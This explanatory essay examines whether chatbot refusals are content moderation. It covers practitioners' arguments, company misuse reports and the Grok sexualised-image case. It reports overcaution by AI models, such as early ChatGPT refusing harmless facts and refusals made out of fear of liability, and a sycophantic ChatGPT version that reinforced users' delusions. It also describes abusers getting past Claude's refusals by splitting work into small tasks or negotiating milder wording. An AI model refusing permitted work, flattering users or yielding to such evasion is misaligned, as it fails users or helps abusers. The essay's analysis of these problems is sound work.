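# How trust-and-safety professionals defend chatbot refusals as content moderation

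## What a refusal is and how platform moderators came to work on chatbots

A refusal occurs when a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, declines all or part of a request for policy or safety reasons, rather than because it can't do the task. Critics often call refusals paternalistic, saying that a company is deciding for adults what they may read, write or think about. Many people who work in trust and safety, the part of a technology company that deals with abuse of its products, call refusals ordinary misuse prevention, much like the work moderators already did on social networks and marketplaces.

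The critics' complaint is usually narrower than the word "paternalism" suggests. *The Virtual Mother-in-Law*, an essay by a frustrated user of Claude, accepts guardrails against violence and crime. It objects to "epistemic paternalism", where the chatbot won't discuss an idea at all, even though nobody proposes to do anything harmful with it. Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* argues that because an exchange with a chatbot is private, it should get lighter rules than a public post, with context or counter-argument instead of outright refusal. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that if a foundation model, a large model on which many products run, won't criticise a politician, the criticism may be missing from all of those products.

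OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The February 2025 edition, since replaced, used the critics' own word when it gave the wish to "avoid being paternalistic" as a reason for making as many default instructions as possible easy for users to override (OpenAI, 2025).

### Trust and safety, and content moderation

David Sullivan, who runs an industry body called the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, defined trust and safety as the function of dealing with unwanted content and behaviour on digital products and services. He traced it back to the bulletin boards of the 1980s. He was speaking on *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (2025), a Lawfare podcast hosted by Kevin Frazier. Iyer, the other guest, used to work on moderation at Meta.

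Content moderation, the part of trust and safety most people have heard of, means deciding under written rules which content a service will allow, limit or remove. Sullivan's colleague Farzaneh Badiei told Shane Tews in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety* (2026) that trust and safety is much broader and runs from designing a product to enforcing its rules.

Sullivan's definition covers chatbots because it includes behaviour as well as content and doesn't require an audience. The term "content moderation" fits them less well. On Facebook, a user writes a post and the company decides whether it stays up, whereas a chatbot user writes a request and the company's own model either writes the answer or doesn't. Declining to write something may not belong in the same category as taking down what somebody else wrote. Sullivan places chatbots somewhere between social media and search,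 and he thinks legal definitions built for either one will be hard to apply to them.

### One request, followed through the system

In a hypothetical case, a user tells ChatGPT that she is writing about a bombing from decades ago and asks how the attackers built the device and got it into the building.

The company's written policy applies first. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the edition in force since 20 November 2026, forbids people to use the company's services for terrorism, violence or developing weapons. It also prohibits real-money gambling, academic dishonesty, political campaigning and attempts to get round the safeguards, so it covers more than physical danger. These rules apply to the user. Our writer is not preparing an attack, and on a plain reading her question breaks none of them.

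*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the 2025 edition, said that one section should cover every reason for which OpenAI intends its models to refuse. An over-refusal is a model's refusal of a request that the company's policy would allow.

The model's training comes next. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI describes training its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. It also wants them to answer neutral questions asked for historical or educational reasons, but without operational detail. So the writer will probably get the story of the plot and how the attackers got inside, but no quantities or assembly steps. The model will then have refused part of her request, and she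 may not notice. OpenAI concedes that the line between benign and harmful uses can be subtle.

Staff decided earlier which answers training should encourage, and no employee looks at her question at this stage. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes that work more fully. The team that writes Anthropic's usage policy also advises the people who fine-tune the model, which means training it further to shape its behaviour. When tests turn up harmful answers, the two groups can change the reward model, a program that scores answers during training. For conversations about self-harm, the team consulted ThroughLine, an online crisis support organisation, partly so that Claude would not simply refuse to engage.

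Filters sit around the model. A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into categories such as "allowed" and "violating". According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company runs classifiers on text, images and audio in real time. It also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Social networks use some of the same tools. To find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), OpenAI uses a classifier from the non-profit Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. According to the IWF's *How We Work With Companies*, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Cohere joined the foundation in 2025.

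When a classifier flags a possible violation, Anthropic can steer Claude's reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a company places ahead of a conversation. In what it calls a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from responding at all. A classifier might well flag a writer's harmless question about how somebody built a bomb. That would be a false positive, and on a service that works like Anthropic's, the writer would get a more guarded answer than the model would otherwise have given, or no answer.

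Human review is slower. When OpenAI's automated systems flag an account or a conversation, trained staff read it alongside the surrounding exchange and the user's behaviour over time. The company says it does this because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent. Reviewers would presumably dismiss the writer's case within minutes. They would take longer if, over several weeks, she had also asked where to buy the ingredients and when the guards at a particular building change shifts, even though each question might pass on its own.

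The last layer is account enforcement, which means warning, limiting or banning a user because of a pattern of behaviour. When OpenAI finds that someone has used ChatGPT to plan violence, it aims to cut off access at once, and it may ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. A banned user can appeal. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

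The refusal could therefore come from the model's own answer or from the filters, and the writer would have trouble telling which. When the Oversight Board tested models with political requests, the refusals took many forms, and some were very short, with no explanation.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a page the company updated in May 2026, summarizes current practice in a way that makes it harder to treat refusals and moderation as one thing. It lists automated detection, user reports and human review, and then the actions OpenAI may take: warnings, account restrictions, limits on sharing, blocked search results, restrictions on the custom chatbots that users build, and removal of forum posts. The list doesn't include refusals by the model, and the appeal procedure is for people against whom OpenAI has taken enforcement action. The list is only illustrative, so the omission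 is weak evidence, and blocking a search result is at least similar to refusing. Still, a user who gets half an answer has no decision to contest, as someone who loses an account does, and can mostly just ask again in different words.

### The moderators who moved

Dave Willner is the clearest example of someone who moved from moderating platforms to working on chatbots. He started at Facebook in 2008 by helping users reset their passwords, according to *Dave Willner*, a biography from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). He then joined the company's original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies. He left in 2013, built the team that wrote Airbnb's community rules between 2015 and 2021, and then worked for OpenAI, first as a consultant and later as its first head of trust and safety.

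He held that post from February 2022 to July 2023, so he was in charge when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI's trust and safety head steps down* reported that he moved to an advisory role because he could not reconcile an intense job with having young children.

OpenAI changed how it policed its customers while Willner worked there. Its usage-policy changelog goes back to 2021, when the company was still vetting developers' applications by type of use. One early entry clarifies that OpenAI did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts. In October 2022, the company let developers go ahead without waiting for approval. On 9 November, weeks before ChatGPT's release, it stopped requiring them to register applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring for violations. Social networks work in roughly the same way, letting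 people in and then watching for abuse. Nothing in the changelog links the decision to Willner.

After OpenAI he took a fellowship at Stanford. In a talk at Harvard in March 2024, *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI*, he argued that the controls on chatbots have much in common with content moderation. He now has a commercial interest in the subject. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute that hosted the talk, lists him as a co-founder of Zentropi. The company's *Content Classifiers That Follow Your Policy* explains that a customer writes a content policy in ordinary language, and a small language model called CoPE labels content according to it. A firm that comes to see its chatbot's safety as a moderation problem is a plausible buyer. This interest is no reason to dismiss him, and he was already training small moderation models at Stanford when he gave the talk.

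Others made the same move after losing their jobs. Sullivan said that layoffs at Twitter and elsewhere scattered trust-and-safety staff across smaller platforms, universities and vendors, and that some of them now work on AI. He was not sure that AI companies make good use of them. He said such a company tends to have one group thinking about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, another concerned with bias and accountability, and a trust-and-safety team, and he doubted that they talk to one another enough. He also said it is tempting to believe that a company that gets the model right at the outset can worry less about monitoring and enforcement. He had been asked what he would advise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or another leading AI company, and he was giving an outsider's impression. He said Altman had "probably" got a lot of people focused on AI safety.

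Two organisations speak for parts of the profession. One is the Integrity Institute, an association and think tank whose members come from 23 countries and have worked inside more than 80 technology companies. *Mission & Vision* explains that "integrity" is the institute's umbrella term for jobs that companies call trust and safety, community safety or anti-abuse. New members affirm an oath to put the public interest first. The institute also takes on commissioned research and consulting, and its partners include corporate teams. While Willner was still at OpenAI, he and the researcher Todor Markov appeared on the institute's podcast to discuss content moderation for ChatGPT. A disclaimer on the page for that episode, *GPT4*, attributes the views only to the participants, so they are not an official position of the institute.

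Badiei calls the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership an industry consortium. Its nine founding members in February 2021 were Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter, Discord, Pinterest, Reddit, Shopify and Vimeo. Axios' *Tech giants list principles for handling harmful content* (2021) noted that American lawmakers were then considering changes to the firms' liability for content. The Partnership asks companies to make commitments on product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency, and gives about 35 examples of good practice. In June 2025 this framework became an international standard, ISO's *The safe framework* (2025), for any organisation that runs trust-and-safety operations on a public-facing digital product. Badiei describes the practices as neutral about particular kinds of content. They cover how a company makes and enforces its rules, so a chatbot company could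 presumably follow them all and still refuse far too much or too little.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Much of the case for refusals as moderation rests on practitioners' testimony. People like Willner know how the work goes day to day, including the failures that companies don't publicize. But they can't say from memory how often a safeguard stops somebody dangerous, or how often it gets in the way of a person like the writer with her bombing.

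Companies' own records come closer to that, because only the companies can see the traffic. But companies count only what they have defined. Iyer recalled that Meta could get its hate speech figures fairly low, partly because it had written the definition, while people kept reporting harms that no policy covered. His example from bullying is the comment "nice sweater", which breaks no rule but may still be cruel. He would rather ask users what has happened to them. A count of blocked chatbot requests also mixes abuse with harmless questions the filter blocked by mistake, and the company cannot tell how much of each there is unless someone checks a sample.

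Outside audits don't rely on the company's count. An auditor sends a set of prompts to one or more models and records the responses, which is a good way to expose inconsistency or over-refusal. But because the auditor chooses the prompts, the results don't show how often real users get similar refusals, or what those users would have done with an answer.

User studies can test how people react to a refusal, such as whether it feels patronising or whether an explanation helps. They are much weaker at showing whether the refusal was justified, because a fraudster whom a chatbot turns away is also likely to find the refusal unhelpful, and fraudsters seldom take part in studies.

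## The practitioners' argument that refusing is a form of moderating

Willner made the fullest case for treating chatbot safety as moderation in his Harvard talk of 21 March 2024. His main subject was how language models could take over work from human moderators, and he introduced the part about controlling chatbots as an aside. His argument is spread across remarks throughout the talk, an edited text of which Prithvi Iyer (2024) published in *Transcript*.

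### Values and sorting

Willner began with why social media moderation is so poor. He thought the main reason was that companies are bad at the work itself, though most explanations concern their motives, such as not caring, not wanting to spend the money, or having bad values. Moderation involves choosing the values behind the rules and then sorting each item according to them, which he called classification. He thought it mostly fails at the sorting, even though people argue about the values because everybody has some.

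One of his examples was Facebook's dispute over breastfeeding photographs around 2010. The hard part was getting a moderation system to tell those photographs consistently from other nudity. He didn't find the question of whether mothers should be able to post them very interesting. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules included a catch-all against anything sexually explicit, and the moderators started removing pictures of people kissing and holding hands.

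His most striking figure comes from Facebook, which asked 12 full-time employees who had worked on CSAM for a year to decide separately which items to report to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for such reports. They agreed about 40% of the time. Willner gave no further detail, but 40% can't be the average agreement between two colleagues. With 12 people and two options, at least 45% of the possible pairs agree on any item, even when the group splits evenly. He probably meant that all 12 agreed on about 40% of the items. If so, and if their errors were independent and the items equally hard, each person still sided with the majority about 93% of the time. That error rate is worrying for this kind of material, but lower than the 40% figure suggests.

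He then described reinforcement learning for chatbots as a process in which staff collect prompts and approved responses, and a mathematical process pushes the model to imitate them. Deciding which responses to approve is the same sorting task, whether a person or another model does it. The remaining controls are filters on what users send and what the model returns, which are already moderation techniques. "It's all the same stuff," he said. On this account, a bad refusal is a classification error that somebody made in the training examples or the filters.

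Willner's best example was early ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it not to help plan violence or describe it graphically, but the model applied this far too broadly and refused to give people facts about sharks or bears, which nobody at OpenAI had wanted. He interpreted the 2024 controversy over historically inaccurate pictures from Google's Gemini in the same way. Judging from outside the company, he suspected badly thought-out instructions or clumsy changes to users' prompts. *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here* (Gahntz, 2023) describes a cruder failure, in which the image generator Midjourney tried to prevent sexualised pictures by blocking words for the reproductive system, including "cervix".

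Willner proposed to fix this by having language models do the sorting. Within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4, he and a couple of engineers had it reading a written policy and matching his own decisions more than 90% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 40%, which probably counts unanimous votes among 12 people rather than a model's agreement with one person. The 12 may have been about as consistent as GPT-4 was. The trial also tested the labelling of content, which is the kind of product Willner's company now sells, and not whether a chatbot refuses the right requests.

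The argument works well for the sharks, but less well for somebody who wants a chatbot to argue a position that the company has deliberately told it not to argue, because better sorting would only make that refusal more reliable. Willner seems to have anticipated this. He predicted that as classification improved, people would fight more about values, because the choice of values would matter more.

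### Adversaries, edge cases and the "speed run"

Integrity Institute co-founder Sahar Massachi wrote up the institute's 2023 podcast with Willner and Markov in *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, concluding that OpenAI's safety staff "are indeed integrity workers". They make trade-offs and design around users trying to beat the system. Some of the work is mundane, such as stopping OpenAI's image generator DALL-E from drawing penises on launch day. According to the institute's show notes, the guests also discussed why T&S, the abbreviation for trust and safety, sometimes stands for "Tradeoffs and Sadness".

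The comparison is strongest for adversarial users. Chatbots often refuse people who will rephrase and try again, and platform moderators have long experience with such users. That experience carries over only partly, though. Answering questions after his talk, Willner pointed out that people who evade a social network's filters are trying to slip something past them, whereas people who attack a chatbot talk to it and try to persuade or bully it. Massachi went further and counted AI alignment as integrity work too, because it involves structure, trade-offs and incentives, but those criteria are broad enough to include running a hospital.

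Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI, instead compared chatbots to Facebook and Google Docs in a guest lecture at Harvard, which the students Yang and Crosier Samuel wrote up. He said people expect Facebook to moderate because it exists for sharing, but don't expect Google Docs to stop them from typing something harmful, because a document is private. Chatbots fall between the two because users expect privacy, but the system shares some responsibility for what it creates, and users may pass the result on in unpredictable ways.

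Reslan told the class that every line creates edge cases, but "ultimately, you do have to draw a line somewhere". The students then voted on whether an image generator should produce pictures such as a Renaissance-style beheading and a plane hitting the Eiffel Tower, and drafted policies to match their votes. All the drafts had loopholes. The exercise shows how hard the job is, and it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a company could avoid drawing a line. It doesn't show whether OpenAI, which employs Reslan, has put its own line in the right place.

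Mike Masnick of Techdirt has argued that services that begin without limits soon adopt them. He wrote his "speed run" through content moderation in November 2022 as advice to Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter. As Yang and Crosier Samuel summarise it, a new platform starts at level one by promising free speech. Within a few levels it bans CSAM, copyright infringement and hate speech. Later it has to deal with wrongful removals and the conflicting laws of different countries. In the passage that Gruber (2022) quoted, Masnick claimed that "basically every major social media platform ends up in this same place eventually". He later explained in Techdirt's *Elon Discovers When Content Moderation Makes Sense* that nobody wants to be on a platform that doesn't enforce some fairly basic rules, though the rules can vary a lot.

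Masnick was writing about social networks, and only half of his argument applies to chatbots. The law on CSAM and copyright applies to AI companies as it does to Twitter. But hateful users ruin a social network by driving other users away, and chatbot users never meet each other. The "speed run" is therefore a good reason to expect every chatbot company to end up refusing some requests, but a much weaker reason to expect them all to end up with similar rules about offensive ideas.

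### Whom a refusal protects

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, so whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on whom it is meant to protect. OpenAI's documents have not always made this distinction clear. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) treats instructions for self-harm and advice for carrying out a violent act as examples of the same conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm, but only the first raises a question of paternalism.

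Someone in the Harvard audience suggested going back to many small platforms, each with its own rules, so that people could choose communities they liked. Willner answered that this works when people want to avoid seeing something, but fails for non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a person, real or generated, made or shared without that person's consent), because the harm comes from other people seeing it. The same reasoning applies to an image generator that won't undress a photograph of a classmate, where the user's right to run his own life is barely relevant.

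The remark does not justify a chatbot's refusal to discuss the risks of a drug with an adult who intends to take it. Such a refusal may still be right, especially if the user is a child or in a crisis, but the company has to defend it on other grounds, and it is fair to call it paternalistic.

Even a refusal that protects third parties can block the wrong person. If a filter stops the writer with her decades-old bombing, she is made worse off for the sake of strangers and could fairly complain of excessive caution. Willner's point about sorting is a better reply to her than to most critics, because a better classifier would have let her through.

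Other refusals seem to protect mainly the company. The DALL-E example looks like one, and so, perhaps, does half of the shark problem. Teaching ChatGPT not to help plan violence protected potential victims, but teaching it not to describe violence graphically protected only the reader, if anyone, or else OpenAI's reputation. Anthropic acknowledges the temptation to refuse for the company's sake. In the constitution it wrote for Claude in January 2026, it asks for real information instead of "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability", The Decoder reported. If a company refuses because it fears lawsuits but words the refusal as concern for the user, the charge that it is patronising is hard to dispute.

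### Privacy, legitimacy and censorship

Critics of the analogy say that a chat is private and that the model, not the user, composes the text. Gahntz, a policy researcher at Mozilla who argued that AI companies should learn from content moderation, granted the second point. That point probably helps the practitioners, because a company has more responsibility for what its own model writes than for a stranger's post, and declining to write something leaves the user free to write it. The privacy objection is harder to answer. Reslan's reply, that people take the results out of the chat, holds for a fake photograph or a phishing email but is weak for a conversation about an unpleasant idea, where the chatbot is much more like Google Docs than Facebook.

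A University of Toronto law professor raised a deeper objection with Willner, doubting that anyone can separate choosing values from applying them, because applying a broad rule to a case requires moral judgment at every step. Courts have no ground truth to consult either. They settle a question for a time, and people accept the result as long as they think the process is legitimate. A model's answers could also settle questions, but it is unclear why anyone should accept them.

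Willner conceded most of this. He agreed about legitimacy, though he said it wasn't his area, and that values and implementation are not fully separate. He also mentioned experiments that use models to gather people's preferences about what the rules should be. But he maintained, more narrowly, that following a given set of instructions is partly a technical skill, which companies can have or lack, and that the procedures courts use would never scale to the internet. In response to another question about who should decide, he said the public could have a say in broad principles, but the detailed wording has to change constantly in response to attacks.

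Willner's concession weakens his argument, because some of the 12 Facebook employees may have disagreed about what deserved a report rather than made mistakes. He also told the audience that the standards most companies publish are more or less public relations for much more detailed internal rules. If AI companies work the same way, users can't read the rules they are supposed to accept, let alone vote on them.

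The last objection is that refusal is censorship. Willner saw no technical difference between moderation and censorship, since both are forms of sorting. He reserved "censorship" for governments because Mark Zuckerberg owns no prisons. He added that governments could use the same techniques, and that official pressure on companies remains a problem. Sullivan told Frazier that people tend to call moderation censorship when it affects things they like and imperative when it affects things they don't.

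Willner's distinction is sound, since a user whom ChatGPT turns away can go to a rival or to a library, but it mostly settles what word to use. The Oversight Board worries that one model's refusals may carry over into every product that runs on it, and that worry applies even if nobody goes to prison. Practitioners recognize it too. According to the account of Reslan's lecture, it is problematic in itself for platforms to decide what speech to allow, and Meta has more say over speech than any one country.

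### Dissent within the field

Several people with the same background accept the comparison with social media but draw a different lesson from it. Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, told Frazier that writing rules for everything people may and may not do is "illegitimate" and impossible. Even a better definition of hate speech would not catch people who stir up hatred by publicising a real crime by a member of another group. He came to prefer design measures such as private accounts by default, limits on how many strangers a new user can contact, and ways for people to decide what they don't want done to them. He expects AI to make moderation more consistent but not to remove bias, because somebody still has to decide what is allowed, which is a reason for caution about Willner's 90%.

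Ravi Iyer's main worry about chatbots is a product that flatters people or poses as a friend to keep them using it, a problem that no refusal policy addresses. He also observed that a person who kept getting questions about building a bomb would become alarmed and tell someone, and he wants designers to make models respond more like that. His approach is better suited to harms that build up over weeks than to a single request for a phishing email, which the model still has to answer or decline.

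Sullivan called the constant talk of models a distraction and said that safety work should concentrate on products, where people use the technology. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* develops the same view, and holds that the results may differ for chatbots but the weighing of risks and trade-offs is the same. On this view, a refusal is one product feature among many. A bot for children and a research tool might run on the same model but need quite different limits. Sullivan also warned lawmakers against turning today's good practices into a fixed checklist.

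The sharpest dissent comes from a former member of Meta's generative AI team, in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*. The author thinks social media companies spent fifteen years on the wrong question, whether a post should stay up or come down. Because a chatbot's answer hasn't been written yet, a company can ask what it should be. A filter that decides whether a general-purpose model may respond to a prompt "just recreates the takedown debate in a new venue". The author would instead use the filter to tell the model about the user's situation, put most of the effort into training the model to use good judgment, and keep checks on the output as a last resort. Narrow products are an exception, since a restaurant's support bot, for example, doesn't need to write screenplays.

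The author also points out that moderators who move from social networks to chatbots lose a way to detect misinformation. Social networks often identified it by how fast and in what pattern people reshared it, with little attention to the content. Conversations between one person and one model leave few such traces.

Forum AI evaluates models' answers against experts' standards. The essay places that work mostly in the training layer, where it also recommends spending the money. Willner's argument still largely applies to this proposal, because experts who score answers as reasonable or unreasonable are sorting them, and they will disagree as the Facebook staff did. But a trained model can give the writer a partial or careful answer, whereas a filter can often only allow or block.

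### From lists of rules to explained principles

AI companies have since moved somewhat closer to Forum AI's position. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, and that it tries to explain the rules it keeps. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to new situations "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Facebook chose strict rules because it couldn't count on thousands of moderators to share its judgment. In 2024 Willner still thought that language models also needed explicit and exhaustive instructions to label content.

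Anthropic admits that relying on judgment makes a model's behaviour less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate, so it prefers clear rules where errors would be severe, where the model's judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Platform moderators work under roughly the same conditions, with determined adversaries and serious harm. The constitution therefore moves away from moderation for everyday requests and stays close to it for dangerous ones. Willner saw an advantage in moderating with language models because they could cite the clause behind each decision. Users may lose that advantage when a refusal rests on judgment, because there may be no clause to cite.

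OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI also responds to the critics' charge in the new text, warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". It tells the model to raise overlooked consequences without treating its own guess as the user's decision.

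It is unclear how much this changes. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He thinks it still consists of rules of action and that its contrast with Claude's constitution has, if anything, grown. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

The new approach doesn't answer the law professor's objection either. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models to respect them, while developers and users choose within those boundaries. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck, but it alone decides what to do with the replies.

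## What running services show about abuse at scale

The case for refusals also rests on scale. If one user in 100,000 attempts some kind of misuse, it probably won't come up on a service with 10,000 users, but it will come up thousands of times on a service with a billion. Because chatbots make text and pictures almost for free, much of the work of dealing with this material falls on the social networks and messaging apps where people post it.

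Four members of the Integrity Institute, including Mehta and Amos, wrote an early statement of the problem, *Why AI May Make Integrity Jobs Harder*, after a group session in April 2023. They gave no figures, but they worried about how much media AI would generate and about "post-hoc safety", in which companies release a product and leave its users to find the faults.

Both worries have proved justified. In spring 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions, and it later admitted that it hadn't tested for sycophancy. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, recalled the episode in a New York Times essay that year, also published in DT Next as *Moral hazard*. The institute members' advice has held up less well. They wanted companies to present AI as a tool for checking work rather than doing it, but by 2026 a weapons group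 in Yemen was using Claude in place of software engineers.

### A worked example

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Suppose each user sends one request a week, 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones. Of 12,000 harmful requests a week, the filter would stop 10,800 and miss 1,200.

The filter also refuses harmless requests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it refuses about 12 million of them, or more than 1,100 for each harmful request it stops. At a rate of 0.01%, it refuses about 120,000, or 11 for each harmful request it stops. Refusing 11 harmless requests may be justified if it stops one sexual image of a child, but not if it stops one rude poem.

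A bigger service has more of both kinds of case, in the same ratio. With 1.2 million users, the 1% filter would stop about 11 harmful requests and refuse 12,000 harmless ones. But scale affects whether people can check the filter's work. If staff at the larger service spent two minutes on every blocked request, they would need about 400,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 10,000 people. At 0.01%, about 110 people could do it. A large service therefore has good reason to automate refusals, and equally good reason to do so carefully.

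The example also assumes that people give up after one attempt. If each rephrased request had an independent 10% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. A filter that works well against casual misuse can do badly against a determined user, unless the company notices the repeated attempts and bans the account.

### What the companies count

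Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. This doesn't mean that abuse rose eightfold, because a ban can follow a breach of the usage policy, the terms of service or the rules on which countries may use Claude, and the published total doesn't separate these reasons. Some users also run accounts in bulk. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Moonshot of sending requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

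Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken. Anthropic reversed about 1,700 bans against 52,000 appeals (3%) in late 2025, and 42,000 against 398,000 (11%) in early 2026. The rate may have risen because the company wrongly banned more people or because it reviewed appeals more generously. Appeals amounted to less than 4% of bans in both periods, and somebody with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban, so these percentages can't be applied to all bans.

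Both companies also report CSAM to NCMEC. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. One user or one image can lead to several reports, and some reports only add information to earlier ones.

Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from hash-matching, so they concerned known files that had been uploaded. A classifier for new material produced another 2,018. Moderating uploads is valuable, but social networks have done it for years, and these reports provide very little evidence about whether Claude should refuse a request. OpenAI's totals don't separate uploads from attempts to generate new material.

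### Whether refusals or bans stopped the abuse

The companies' investigations of individual cases are more helpful. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that these networks were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a refusal that worked as intended but didn't protect the target. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead without the model's help. OpenAI banned the account. According to the report, the wider effort appeared to involve hundreds of staff, thousands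 of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports partial refusals by its models. The models wouldn't write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying. When asked to design a system for monitoring public opinion online, they gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. They wrote comments blaming data centres for high electricity bills, which looked like opinions that many Americans sincerely hold. OpenAI banned the accounts. Most of the posts it found had attracted little or no engagement. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since it depends on data centres and a related network had attacked it.

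Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a rare figure for refusals. Claude refused nine out of ten overtly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building phishing pages and spyware aimed at people in Iran. It refused less reliably when the user split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development. In another case, a user was building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia. Claude identified a document as political defamation and balked, so the user negotiated milder wording and carried on. In the Yemeni case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the group still got help with guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

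Bans cut off everything an account can do, but people come back. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news. A ban may also come too late. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned him.

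Fraud cases mostly end in bans. OpenAI shut down a Cambodian romance scam whose operators' messages suggested it was taking thousands of dollars a day, though the company couldn't verify this. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) explains that the company began investigating another Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp. Because AI made scam content easy to generate, WhatsApp had more work to do, and it then helped OpenAI find the source.

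In October 2026 OpenAI reported on a Russian operation in Latin America that had more reach than any it had disrupted before. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they ran a fake research centre, and that much of what it published was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know Russians were in charge. Refusing every request for propaganda would therefore have blocked fairly little of what the operators used ChatGPT for.

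### Grok and the edited photographs

Much stronger evidence for refusals comes from a service that refused too few requests. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to alter photographs of real women and children. A new editing feature accepted prompts such as "put her in a bikini", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), and Grok posted the results publicly.

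*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives one of the two main estimates of how many such images Grok made. It reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The reporters had two AI models sort 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand, according to a syndicated version, The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

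The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images made by Grok and judged about 65% of them sexualised. It also found 101 sexualised images of children. Grok made about 4.6 million images over 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so the sample implies totals of roughly 3 million sexualised images and 23,000 sexualised images of children. The estimate for children is based on those 101 images, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

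CCDH's larger figure includes images of people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. CCDH also didn't examine the prompts or original photographs, or determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so the figure isn't a count of non-consensual intimate imagery. Some of the pictures presumably showed invented people, or users who wanted to see themselves in a bikini. But even if only one in ten showed a real person who hadn't agreed, that would be 300,000 non-consensual pictures in 11 days, far more than a moderation team could review and remove as they appeared.

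X first warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to a company statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Punishing users instead of refusing their requests does little for a woman whose photo has been altered, because the fake image already exists. X then limited the feature to paying users and restricted it further on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to produce undressed images of people.

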